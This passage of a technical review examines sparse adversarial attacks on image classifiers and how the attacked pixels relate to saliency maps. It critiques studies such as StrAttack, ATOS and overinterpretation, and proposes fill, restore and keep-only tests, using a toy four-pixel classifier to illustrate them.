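A baseline that spreads pixels evenly also doesn't account for any shared preference for the centre. A shuffled baseline is better because it scores each attack against the masks of other pictures. If an attack averages 0.77 on its own pictures' masks and 0.74 on those of other pictures, most of the match does not depend on the individual picture.

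Percentile thresholds do not fully solve the area problem, because the adversarial saliency map contains many exact zeros. A threshold at the 90th percentile should mark 10% of the positions and give a chance score of 0.32, but lower thresholds can mark fewer positions than expected. In the simplified version of the map, a colour value scores above zero only if brightening it raises the target's score and lowers the true class's score. If the signs of the two gradients were independent and evenly split, three quarters of the values would be zero. Every threshold from the 30th percentile to about the 75th would then produce the same mask, covering 25% of the positions. Studies should therefore report the mask's actual area.

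### Later studies

Imtiaz and colleagues chose not to use class activation maps as the ground truth because these and other saliency maps fail in several cases. SAIF's score of 0.126 measures overlap with bounding boxes, so it cannot be compared with StrAttack's 0.77. A bounding box also marks where the object is, which may differ from the regions the network uses. If a network recognises cows partly by the grass around them, an attack on that grass changes pixels the network uses, even though they lie outside the box.

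*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) lists "improved interpretability" among the benefits of its group-sparse attack and reports that the attack increased group-wise sparsity by 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet for randomly chosen targets. Group-wise sparsity concerns how few groups of pixels the attack changes and does not measure their overlap with a saliency map, so an attack could change a single group that lies entirely outside the region the map highlights.

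Heshmati and colleagues also use the interpretability score and the adversarial saliency map to evaluate ATOS, their October 2025 attack framework. They plot the scores as curves for different thresholds but do not give the numerical values. ATOS scored higher than StrAttack on all the datasets and networks they tested. It scored about the same as Homotopy, another group-sparse attack, which they ran only on CIFAR-10. They conclude that ATOS changes locations that are more critical to the network's decision.

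That conclusion is too strong, partly because the attacks changed very different numbers of pixels. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, with the hardest target class for each picture, StrAttack changed an average of 17,672 pixels (35% of a 224 by 224 picture) and ATOS changed 3,829 (8%). If all changes were equal in size, a mask covering 10% of the picture could contain at most 28% of StrAttack's changes, which would limit its score to 0.53. The same mask could contain all of ATOS's changes, for a score of 1. Part of the gap between the curves could therefore come from the difference in the number of changed pixels.

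The comparison with Homotopy has a different problem, which is that the two curves may cover different sets of pictures. With the hardest target classes on CIFAR-10, Homotopy succeeded on 51% of pictures and ATOS on all of them, so the sets differ if each curve includes only successful attacks.

### When the map and the attack use the same gradients

An attack can match a saliency map because both use the same gradients. While the picture still has its original label, StrAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack are both designed to reduce the true class's logit minus the target's. The gradient of this difference combines the same two gradients that the simplified adversarial saliency map multiplies. Wherever that product is large for a colour value, the gradient used in the attack's first step is also large. A high score for the match therefore shows mainly that the gradients on the clean picture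 remained a reasonable guide to the attack's later steps.

Xu and colleagues' map also accounts only for brightening pixels. It assigns zero to any pixel that would help the attack if darkened, so an attack that darkens such a pixel scores lower even if it follows the gradient perfectly.

The four-pixel classifier illustrates both problems. The table compares its two successful one-pixel attacks and the shortest possible change to all four pixels. The first mask marks the only pixel with a positive score on the brightening map, and the other two masks each mark the two highest-scoring pixels:

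| Attack | Brightening map (pixel 3) | Gradient size (pixels 1 and 3) | Gradient times input (pixels 1 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiten pixel 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Blacken pixel 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortest change to all four | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The shortest change scores 0.97 on the gradient mask because it alters each pixel in proportion to its gradient, except where a pixel reaches the limit of its valid range. It scores slightly below the 0.71 expected by chance on the mask from gradient times input, which measures contribution. The classifier and the attack are the same in both cases, so the difference in scores comes only from the choice of map.

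Network architecture can also give attack locations and saliency maps a shared pattern. In one example from Heshmati and colleagues, the changes to a vision transformer's input followed its patch grid even though the attack had no group penalty. A gradient map of the same network may well show the same grid, and it would then match the attack locations partly because of the patches.

An analyst can reduce this circularity by using an attack that needs no gradients, such as Sparse-RS, or a map built from measured changes in the classifier's output, such as those from the one-pixel tests at the start of CornerSearch. Comparisons with class activation maps, which come from late feature maps, are less circular than comparisons with gradient maps, but they still depend on the same network.

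### How well gradients rank pixels

A more direct way to assess a gradient map is to change the pixels and see whether the margin moves as predicted. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* did this partway through an attack, using 64 pictures per network on which the attack had not yet succeeded. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was weak at best, and no higher than 0.28 for any network.

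This correlation compares the sizes of the effects. Most readers use a saliency map to see which pixels matter more than others, so the rank correlation is more relevant. The paper also measured it for pixels already in the support, by restoring each one and recording how much the margin recovered:

| Networks | Pixels to add | Pixels already changed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.00 | 0.14 |
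| CIFAR-10, nine attack-resistant networks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained on sparse attacks | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| ImageNet, normal training | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four attack-resistant networks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

On the two networks trained on sparse attacks, the ranking was slightly worse than a random order. A gradient map of such a network could direct a reader away from the pixels where a large change does the most damage.

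The highest-ranked pixels are the ones a reader notices first. For four attack-resistant networks, the paper reports the average effect of adding pixels from the top 0.1% of the ranking. This is about 50 pixels in an ImageNet picture and one pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. A negative number means that the margin fell, as the attacker wants:

| Network | Predicted change in margin | True change in margin |
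|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.079 | +0.053 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.564 | −0.110 |

On the two ImageNet networks, changing the pixels that looked most promising made the classifier more secure on average. According to the paper, the classifier's response is also most non-linear for the pixels with the largest gradients, so those gradients change most as the pixel values change. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top pixel helped the attack, but only by about a sixth to a fifth of the predicted amount.

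These results may understate how accurate gradient maps are on clean pictures. The attack had already placed its full budget of pixels, and may have already changed the pixels where the gradient was right. The results also cover only pictures on which the attack had not yet succeeded. A test on clean pictures would need to compare the gradient map with the measured effect of changing each pixel alone.

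Gradients were somewhat more useful for choosing colours. Of the eight extreme colours, the one the gradient indicated was the best in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. A gradient can therefore help show how to change a pixel even when it is a poor guide to which pixel to change.

The better results for pixels already changed suggest a different map for explaining a finished attack on an ImageNet network, one that multiplies the gradient at the attacked picture by the change the attack made to each pixel. If the attack changed only a few pixels, though, restoring each one in turn measures its effect directly and takes little compute. An attack that changed 20 pixels needs only 20 extra runs of the network.

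### Attacks steered by saliency maps

Some attacks use a saliency map to choose their pixels. JSMA uses the adversarial saliency map, and LP-BFGS uses an attribution method. The chosen pixels closely match the map by design, so the match is not evidence that the map is accurate. The attack's success rate is more informative, because an accurate map should help the attack succeed with fewer pixels than other ways of choosing them.

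*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a test of this kind in its comparison of attacks. GreedyPixel (2025) ranks pixels by gradient saliency on the clean picture, then changes them one at a time in that fixed order. With 20 pixels, it failed on 48% to 69% of test pictures across the nine attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks, while Sparse-RS, which chooses pixels at random, failed on 6% to 18%. With 50 pixels on the five ImageNet networks, GreedyPixel failed on 19% to 59% and Sparse-RS on 5% to 40%.

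Sparse-RS also had thousands of chances to replace a bad pixel, while GreedyPixel could not replace any. So the gap shows that the highest-ranked pixels in a gradient map are a poor final choice, but the map may still contain useful information.

The paper's tests of different GRS settings isolate the ranking better. On 500 ImageNet pictures and two attack-resistant ResNet-50 networks, three versions of the attack differed only in how closely they followed the gradient when choosing pixels to add:

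| Choice of pixels to add | Pictures unbroken, first network | Pictures unbroken, second network |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gradient | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Follow it loosely | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Follow it closely | 13.0% | 11.0% |

Following the gradient loosely worked slightly better than ignoring it, but following it closely worked worse than ignoring it. On CIFAR-10, an earlier version of GRS failed on 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more pictures when it ignored the gradient's rankings for both adding and removing pixels. These effects are small compared with the loss from removing the acceptance check.

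### Sparse saliency maps after adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks have sparse gradient maps, which look like a natural counterpart to sparse attacks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* attributes this sparsity to L∞ training, which penalizes the sum of the absolute gradients.

A linear approximation shows why this penalty favours a few strong pixels. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the loss can rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. That sum is 7 for two pixels with gradients 3 and 4, but only 5 if the gradients are 0 and 5. The gradient's Euclidean length is 5 in both cases, so training against L2 attacks, which penalises that length, does not favour the second pair.

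The measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* fit this explanation. When the attack drew pixels according to their gradient scores, the paper calculated how many pixels it was effectively choosing among. A smaller number means that a few pixels dominate the ranking. On CIFAR-10, where about 1,004 pixels were available, L∞ training gave smaller numbers than L2 training in all three pairs of networks with the same architecture:

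| Architecture | L∞ training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 521 | 737 |
| ResNet-18 | 492 | 718 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 533 | 739 |

A normally trained PreAct ResNet-18 had 625, between the two adversarially trained versions. On ImageNet, with 50,126 pixels available, the number was about 1,018 for a normally trained ResNet-50 and 2 for three convolutional networks with L∞ training. These figures come from images partway through an attack, and the scores also depend on how much each pixel can still change, so they test the saliency maps of clean images only indirectly.

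A sparse map may be inaccurate for large changes. In two of those three convolutional networks, changing the top-ranked pixels moved the margin the wrong way. The empty parts of a sparse map may also contain pixels that a sparse attack can use.

The difference in sparsity also makes it harder to compare interpretability scores before and after adversarial training. With a fixed numerical threshold, the mask of a sparse map may cover much less of the picture, which lowers the chance score. With a fixed percentile, the masks cover the same area, but the sparse map's mask may be mostly pixels with almost no gradient, as when the mask covers 30% of the picture but 5% of the pixels hold nearly all of the gradient. An analyst should use several mask sizes, including a very small one, and give the chance score for each.

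### Regions of importance and regions of attack

Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues (2020), in *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images*, divided pictures into regions according to both a saliency map and an attack. Their region of importance contains the pixels that score above a threshold on a class activation map. Their region of attack contains the pixels that an attack changes by more than a second threshold. Together these produce four groups:

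| | Changed by the attack | Not changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region of importance | Useful and vulnerable | Useful, not vulnerable |
| Outside the region of importance | Vulnerable, not useful | Neither |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose a defence that blocks out the pixels they class as vulnerable but not useful. In theory, this should make the attack harder without removing the information needed to classify the image.

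The two regions are not enough to justify these labels. In the four-pixel classifier, let the region of importance be pixels 1 and 4, which contribute most to the margin. The strongest one-pixel attack whitens pixel 3, so pixel 3 counts as vulnerable but not useful, and pixel 1 as useful but not vulnerable. But blackening pixel 1 also changes the predicted class. If a defender fixes pixel 3 at black, the classifier still classifies the clean picture correctly, but an attacker can blacken pixel 1 instead. An attack may leave a pixel unchanged only because changing it was unnecessary, so that pixel may be as vulnerable as one the attack changed.

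The size of each group also needs to be compared with the size expected by chance. If the region of importance covers 40% of the picture and the region of attack covers 10%, they would overlap by chance on 4% of the picture. Another 6% would be "vulnerable, not useful", the group that Chattopadhyay and colleagues want to block. A large group of this kind is therefore no evidence that attacks avoid what the network uses. The thresholds make this harder to judge, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend choosing them to keep accuracy high and weaken the attack as much as possible. The regions then partly reflect what makes the defence work.

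Chattopadhyay and colleagues also build a region for a whole class of pictures by taking the union of the regions from its individual pictures. This union grows with the number of pictures. If each attack region covered a random 5% of its picture, the union of 50 regions would cover about 92%. They assume that the regions fall in similar places across a class, which would slow this growth. Counting how often each pixel appears would test that assumption and show more than the union does.

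### Interpreting high and low overlap

The meaning of an overlap between attacked pixels and a saliency map depends on whether the map estimates contribution or sensitivity. Class activation maps and gradient times input estimate how much each part of the image contributes to the class score. Plain gradients and adversarial saliency maps estimate how the class scores respond to small changes in pixel values.

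| Type of map | Overlap clearly above chance | Overlap at or below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the true class | The attack tends to change places that support the true class | The attack may be adding evidence for another class, or using weaker evidence elsewhere |
| Sensitivity to small changes | The attack tends to change places with steep slopes, possibly because it follows the same gradients | The slopes may be a poor guide to large changes |

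High overlap with a contribution map best supports the claim that the classifier relies on the attacked pixels. This support is still indirect, because an attack can change a dog's head without removing any evidence for "dog". It may add part of another animal there, and the locations would be the same as if it had removed evidence. High overlap with a sensitivity map does not support the claim, even when the map is accurate, as pixel 3 of the four-pixel classifier shows.

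Low overlap does not show that the network ignores the region marked by the map, because many different sets of pixels may be enough to change the label and an attack returns only one of them. It does not show that the map is wrong either, because an accurate contribution map of the true class can miss every pixel of an attack that works by raising another class's score. For a targeted attack, the analyst should also compare the changed pixels with the target class's map of the clean picture. Overlap with only the target's map would suggest that the attack strengthens existing evidence for the target, but if the pixels overlap neither map, the attack may be creating new evidence or using pixels that both maps miss.

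## Testing whether the changed pixels hide evidence or add it

A sparse attack can lower the margin by hiding evidence the network was using or by adding new evidence. Only hidden evidence suggests that the network relied on what the pixels originally showed. The changed positions can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the pixel values and some extra runs of the network.

### Obscuring noise and leading noise

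In 2025, Lin and colleagues named the two cases "obscuring noise", which covers essential features of the true class, and "leading noise", which adds essential features of the wrong one. Their main example is a photograph of a candle that their attack makes VGG-16 label "toilet tissue". They compared the clean and attacked pictures using Grad-CAM maps and the more detailed Guided Grad-CAM maps. The maps highlighted the wick in the clean picture. Lin and colleagues then drew two boxes on the attacked picture, one around changes that covered the wick and another around changes within the shape of toilet tissue.

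They argue that earlier attacks changed too many pixels for this kind of analysis. Their attack changed 57 colour values on average to fool VGG-16 on every ImageNet picture, with any wrong label allowed. BruSLeAttack, the next sparsest attack that always succeeded, changed 164, and SparseFool changed 234. With a chosen target class, their attack changed 136 and BruSLeAttack changed 678. Changing 136 colour values affects between 46 and 136 pixels, which is few enough to inspect one by one.

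There is much less evidence for the two kinds of noise. It consists of two pictures, the candle and a canoe that ResNet-50 labels "wing" after the attack. Lin and colleagues sorted the changes by eye and did not remove either group to see which class score changed. They also compared a "candle" map of the clean picture with a "toilet tissue" map of the attacked one, and maps for two classes can highlight different places even on the same picture. A "toilet tissue" map of the clean picture would show whether the attack created the region highlighted in the attacked picture or strengthened one that was already there.

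The attack's rules also restrict what it can hide or add. Under the paper's formulas, a colour value x can change by at most the smaller of x and 1 − x. A value of 0.3 can fall to 0 or rise to 0.6, but pure black and pure white cannot change. The attack therefore cannot add a white mark to a black background, even if the network is very sensitive to one. In the four-pixel classifier, it could not change pixels 3 and 4, and could lower the margin of 1.70 by only 0.35.

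### Marks that resemble the wrong class

SparseFool's changes sometimes look like parts of the wrong class. Besides the plane parts on pictures of birds, Modas and colleagues found marks resembling antlers, mostly around the animal's head, when the wrong label was "deer". SparseFool has no chosen target and moves the image toward a nearby wrong class, so nobody had specified "deer" in advance. The antler-like marks make it harder to interpret the finding that SparseFool's changes gather around heads, because an attack that adds antlers changes much the same area as one that hides eyes and ears.

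Modas and colleagues did not count how often the changes resembled the wrong class, and they already knew the wrong label when they looked. The median attack on this CIFAR-10 network changed 1.27% of the pixels, or about 13. With so few pixels, a viewer who expects to see antlers may well see them. A blind test would show viewers only the changes and ask which of the nine possible wrong labels the network chose. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

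### Promotion and suppression

Several of the researchers behind StrAttack replaced visual judgement with a measurement. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, divide the attacked picture into squares of 13 by 13 pixels. They undo the changes in one square at a time and record two effects:

- d₀, the amount by which the true class's logit recovers
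- d_t, the amount by which the target class's logit falls

If either effect is negative or tiny, they replace it with a small positive number. The promotion-suppression ratio of the square is then

r = log₂(d_t / d₀)

A ratio above 1 means the changes mainly promote the target class, a ratio below −1 means they mainly suppress the true class, and anything in between counts as balanced. If undoing one square raises the true logit by 0.4 and lowers the target's by 2.0, the ratio is log₂(2.0/0.4), or about 2.3, so the square mainly promotes the target class.

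Squares with hardly any effect can still get extreme ratios. With a minimum of 0.001, a square that changes the target's logit by 0.01 and leaves the true class's unchanged has a ratio of 3.3. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by displaying only the top 70% of squares, ranked by the sum of the two effects.

Their examples include both changes that suppress the true class and changes that promote the target. When the C&W attack (Carlini and Wagner's dense L2 attack) made the classifier label a badger as a "computer", most squares promoted the target. When it made the classifier label a Japanese spaniel as a "bullfrog", the changes on the spaniel's face mainly suppressed the true class, while those in the area that the class activation map linked to "bullfrog" mainly promoted the target. When the target was "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer", the promoting squares were in different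 places. Squares that balanced the two effects tended to appear where the maps of the two classes overlapped.

Xu and colleagues tested 5,000 attacked ImageNet pictures, but they do not report how often each type of change occurred. Their results also come mostly from dense attacks. StrAttack, the sparsest of the four, still changed 10% to 12% of the colour values.

Many of those changes were unnecessary. Xu and colleagues ranked the squares by effect, excluded the weakest, which together accounted for up to 30% of the total effect, and reran the attacks on the rest. StrAttack still succeeded every time, with about 40% fewer changed values and a smaller L2 distance. Some of the original changes may therefore have neither hidden nor added evidence that mattered.

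They also ran StrAttack on a picture of a flatworm with "knot" as the target, allowing changes only where the class activation map supported "flatworm". The largest change in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2 in L2 length. Their explanation, that the attack has to promote "knot" in a different region, is plausible, but confining an attack to any smaller region tends to make it harder. Repeating the test with other regions of the same size would show how much of the increase came from the choice of region.

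The ratio also does not exactly measure whether an attack hides evidence or adds it, because the true class's logit can fall either when the attack covers a feature of that class or when it adds a feature that counts against it. In the two-class version of the four-pixel classifier, whitening pixel 3 moves each class's score by 1.10, and blackening pixel 1 moves each by 0.90. Both changes have a ratio of zero and count as balanced, although whitening pixel 3 adds brightness where there was none and blackening pixel 1 removes brightness that supported the correct class.

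### The conflicting-saliency hypothesis

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* suggested in 2019 that a changed pixel works by disturbing the network's saliency map. It compared the attack to a magician who draws the audience's attention to one hand while the other performs the trick, but left testing this hypothesis to later work.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, tested this on a ResNet for CIFAR-10. They compared projected gradient descent, which changes the whole picture slightly, with an attack that changes a few pixels. For each attack, they made gradient and Grad-CAM maps of the clean and attacked pictures, once for the true class and once for the wrong class. The candle example lacked this comparison.

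The few-pixel attack changed the true class's maps only a little but changed the wrong class's maps substantially. The Grad-CAM maps either concentrated on the changed pixels or moved away from them. Kotyan and Vargas interpret this as the pixels drawing the network's attention or diverting it. The dense attack instead spread out the gradient maps and strongly distorted the true class's Grad-CAM maps.

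A nearly unchanged map for the true class is weak support for the idea that sparse attacks add evidence for another class, because a map can keep its shape while the class score falls. The study also shows only a few example pictures and gives no rates. The explanation that an attack "draws attention or diverts it" fits almost any movement of the map, so a stricter test would predict the direction in advance. It would also include equally large pixel changes that leave the label correct, since those may move the maps too.

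### A task where the lost information is known

*Exploring Adversarial Examples* used a task simple enough to check whether a changed pixel had destroyed the information needed for the right answer. Each black-and-white picture contained one line through the centre, and the task was to classify whether the line's angle was between 0 and 40 degrees. The researchers made 15 versions of the task, with pictures from 16 by 16 to 80 by 80 pixels. For each version, they trained five small convolutional networks on every possible picture, and all 75 networks learned to classify their pictures perfectly.

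The researchers then flipped every pixel of every picture, one at a time. One version had 4,228 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, which required about 17 million flips per network. Every network made mistakes, but only on lines close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the correct answer changes.

Lost information could explain some of these mistakes, but it does not appear to be the main cause. Two lines on opposite sides of the boundary can differ by as few as two pixels, and flipping one of those two leaves a picture equally close to both lines. If most of the mistakes arose this way, the successful flips would lie along the edges of the lines. The researchers found the highest success rates away from those edges, and the vast majority of successful flips left a picture that still clearly belonged to its original class.

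Most of these attacks flipped a pixel away from the line, which added a dot to the empty background and left the line intact. The success rate at each position is better evidence for this than the total number of successes, because the line covers so little of the picture that most flips miss it anyway. The result may not carry over to photographs, because the networks' training images contained no stray dots and a photograph has far more content for an attack to hide. The share of flips that succeeded also fell as the pictures got larger.

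### Three tests for a finished attack

An analyst can test any successful sparse attack in three ways, after first removing idle pixels from its support:

1. **Fill the support.** In the clean picture, replace the pixels in the support with a neutral value and measure the margin. If it falls sharply, the network relied on what those pixels showed, compared with the neutral value.
2. **Restore pixels one at a time.** In the attacked picture, return one pixel to its original value, record the scores of the correct class and the rival, and put the attack's value back before trying the next pixel.
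3. **Keep only the support.** Replace everything outside the support with a neutral value. Do this once with the original pixels and once with the attack's, and compare both results with a completely blank picture.

The fill test divides the attack's total effect into two parts. If m is the margin, x the clean picture, x_fill the filled picture and x_adv the attacked picture, then

m(x) − m(x_adv) = [m(x) − m(x_fill)] + [m(x_fill) − m(x_adv)]

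The first bracket measures the effect of removing the original content, and the second measures the effect of replacing the neutral value with the attack's values. The equation holds for any network. The analyst should also fill random sets of the same number of pixels with the neutral value, because blanking out any part of a picture may lower the margin a little.

The restore test should record scores as well as labels. Suppose an attack on the four-pixel classifier whitens pixel 3 and blackens pixel 1, which lowers the margin to −2.30. Restoring pixel 1 alone raises it to −0.50, and restoring pixel 3 alone raises it to −0.10. The label stays wrong both times, so the label alone would make both pixels look unnecessary to the attack, even though they account for 1.80 and 2.20 of the drop in margin, respectively. In a real network, the effect of restoring one pixel can depend on the others,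 so the analyst should also restore pixels in groups.

The keep-only test needs a blank picture for comparison because a black picture already has a margin of −0.75 in the four-pixel classifier, so even a pixel with no effect would appear to produce the wrong label. Adding only a white pixel 3 lowers the margin to −2.95, so this pixel adds evidence for the rival. Adding only pixel 1 at its original brightness raises the margin from −0.75 to 1.05, enough for the correct label. For a real network, a few dots on a plain background look nothing like the training pictures, so this test is best used to support the other two.

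### How the fill decides the answer

The result of the fill test depends on which value counts as neutral. The table divides the effects of the two successful one-pixel attacks on the four-pixel classifier, which blacken pixel 1 or whiten pixel 3:

| Fill | Pixel 1: content lost | Pixel 1: new value | Pixel 3: content lost | Pixel 3: new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
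| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| White (1) | −0.20 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

The classifier, the picture and the attacks are the same in every row. With a black fill, the attack on pixel 1 only hides evidence and the attack on pixel 3 only adds it. A white fill reverses both conclusions, because darkness then counts as content that an attack can hide or add. With a mid-grey fill, each attack both hides and adds evidence.

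The test can't distinguish hidden evidence from added evidence if it fills the changed pixels with the same values the attack used. If the attack turned a pixel black, for example, filling that pixel with black repeats the attack, so the test will attribute the whole effect to lost content. Pure black and pure white are poor fills because sparse attacks often use extreme values.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) compared several ways of representing missing information. One replaces each value with its average over the dataset, and another replaces it with a random value from the data. These two have the same effect on average in a linear model, and they found this to be roughly true in neural networks as well. Replacing values with zeros changed the predictions more, so they preferred the average.

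The average colour is not always a neutral fill for a single pixel, because a dot of it can stand out against a blue sky. The pixel can instead be filled with the average of the nearby unchanged pixels, which removes the detail but keeps the local colour. An analyst should choose at least two fills before running the test and report the results for each. If the conclusion changes with the fill, the test does not show whether the attack hid evidence or added it.

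Choosing pixels by how much filling them harms the classification would create another problem. Carter and colleagues warn that searching for a small set of features whose removal changes the decision can produce adversarial artefacts. Such a search is itself a sparse attack, restricted to one replacement value.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues ask which pixels are enough to support the network's decision when everything else is missing. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels S such that

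f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f is the network's confidence in its decision, τ is a chosen threshold, and x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by a neutral value. The pixels in S keep their original values, so the method needs no adversarial changes.

The search starts with the whole picture and masks one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose masking lowers the confidence least, until every pixel is masked. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 525,000 runs of the network. The resulting subset may not be the smallest possible, but masking any single pixel in it lowers the confidence below the threshold.

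The fill affects this method too. Suppose the four-pixel classifier must reach a margin of at least 1. With a black fill, the search returns pixel 1, which gives a margin of 1.05 on its own. With a mid-grey fill, it returns pixel 3, which gives 1.25. The strongest attack changes pixel 3, so an analyst who used black would conclude that the attack missed the sufficient subset, while one who used mid-grey would find an exact match.

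### Overinterpretation

The same four researchers later applied the method to standard image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). A classifier overinterprets, by their definition, when it treats parts of a picture that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the pixels sufficient for 99% confidence made up, on average, 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or 22 to 26 pixels.

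They also kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in the search and masked the rest. A ResNet18 classified these pictures with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for full pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people shown the selected 5% from 100 pictures averaged 19.2% accuracy. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half.

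For ImageNet, the researchers sped up the method by using gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time. Inception-v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the picture to reach 90% confidence. The sufficient pixels were often outside the main object. In a picture of a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, and in pictures of traffic lights and street signs they included sky. An attack that changed the sky in such a picture might therefore be hiding evidence, even though a person would call those pixels irrelevant.

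The search also often discarded the highest-saliency pixels first, and the network remained confident without them. This is further evidence that a pixel can score highly on a gradient map without being needed for the decision.

These subsets show whether pixels are sufficient for a decision, which is not quite the same as whether the network relies on them. One picture can have several separate subsets that each support the decision, and the network may combine them differently when given the whole picture. The search also optimises the masked picture for high confidence. The CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more confident on the selected 5% of pixels than on full pictures, and the selected pixels worked poorly on other networks. One ResNet18 classified its selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 from a separate training run reached only 25.8% on the same pixels.

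Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets nevertheless contain real patterns from the dataset, because new networks trained on them reached high accuracy. But a ResNet20 trained and tested on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.9%, while one trained on full pictures reached only 92.5%. Removing 95% of the pixels should not make the task easier, so the new network probably learned to infer the ResNet18's prediction from the choice of pixels.

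The subsets' locations also depend on the search. On CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for ResNet20 gathered along the bottom border because of how the program broke ties. When the researchers broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. Their gradient-based search tended to select pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10. They used the same search on ImageNet and interpreted a concentration along the borders as heavy reliance on the background, but some of that concentration may come from the search. The subsets are still sufficient at the chosen threshold, but their positions alone do not show that the network relies more on the borders than on other parts of the picture.

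## Repeating the analysis with other runs, attacks and networks

The border pixels in Carter and colleagues' subsets moved towards the centre when the program broke ties differently, although the network and pictures stayed the same. The set of pixels a sparse attack changes can also depend on the search. An analyst can find out how much of a location pattern comes from the network by repeating the work and changing one thing at a time: the position of the changed pixel, then the random seed, then the attack, then the network.

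### Moving a successful change to another pixel

In 2019, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* tested how much a one-pixel attack depends on the pixel's exact position. Vargas and Su attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures on two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the much deeper ResNet. After each successful attack, they returned to the original picture and made the same change at one random pixel, and separately at one of the eight pixels next to the one that had worked.

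| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful one-pixel attacks | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
| Same change still works at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change still works at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

An adjacent pixel was about seven times as likely to work as a random one on LeNet, and about ten times as likely on ResNet, so position clearly matters. But 3.1% of 1,024 pixels is about 32, so in the pictures that the attack broke on ResNet, the same change would have worked at about 32 positions on average, and on LeNet at about 50. The attack returns only one position per picture. These averages may combine a few fragile pictures that fail almost anywhere with many that fail at only one or two positions.

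Vargas and Su attribute this to receptive fields. A unit in a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of its input, and changing any pixel in the patch changes the sum. Neighbouring pixels feed mostly the same units. A 3 by 3 filter covers a given pixel from nine positions, and six of those also cover the pixel beside it. Vargas and Su cite the similar rates on two very different networks as support.

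Shared receptive fields can explain why changing a neighbouring pixel instead often works, but not why it fails about two times in three. Two pixels in the same patch enter the sum with different weights, which may even have opposite signs. The breast-tissue network that Alatalo and colleagues attacked is an extreme case, because nearly all attacks that hid mitosis ended on even coordinates. None of the eight neighbours of such a pixel has two even coordinates, so the adjacent-pixel test would probably fail on that network even though the neighbours share receptive fields. Moving the change by two pixels would be a better test there.

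The same numbers have other possible explanations. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so the same change starts from a similar colour. Differential evolution also finds large vulnerable areas more easily than isolated vulnerable pixels, so the pixels it finds are more likely than other vulnerable pixels to have vulnerable neighbours. Finally, successful attacks tend to be near the centre of the picture, so a pixel adjacent to one tends to be more central than a random pixel. A fairer control would move the change to a position where the attack succeeded on another picture.

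Vargas and Su tried only one neighbour per picture, so a rate of 31.3% could mean that every vulnerable pixel has two or three vulnerable neighbours out of eight, or that about a third of them have eight and the rest have none. Testing all eight would distinguish these cases and take 13,104 runs of the ResNet, far fewer than the original attacks needed. They also kept the colour values fixed, so a failure at the new position shows only that this change does not work there, and another colour might.

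Only two or three of the 32 positions are adjacent pixels, so most must lie farther away. An analyst should therefore try several distances, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, and test each position with both the attack's colour and a newly chosen one. If success falls slowly with distance, the attack has found a vulnerable patch, and the pixel's exact coordinates mean little. If success disappears after one pixel, the cause could be the network's stride, or a colour that works only at that pixel. If the change works almost anywhere, its position carries almost no information about the picture's content.

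### What propagation maps add

The same paper follows a changed pixel through the network with propagation maps. For each layer, a map compares the feature maps of the clean and attacked pictures. The 2020 version of *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* defines the map of layer i as

PM_i = max_k |F_i,k − F_i,k^adv|

where F_i,k is feature map k of that layer for the clean picture and F_i,k^adv is the same feature map for the attacked one. A second version averages the differences over k instead of taking the largest. (The 2019 version prints both formulas without the absolute value, which would hide many increases and let increases and decreases cancel in the average.)

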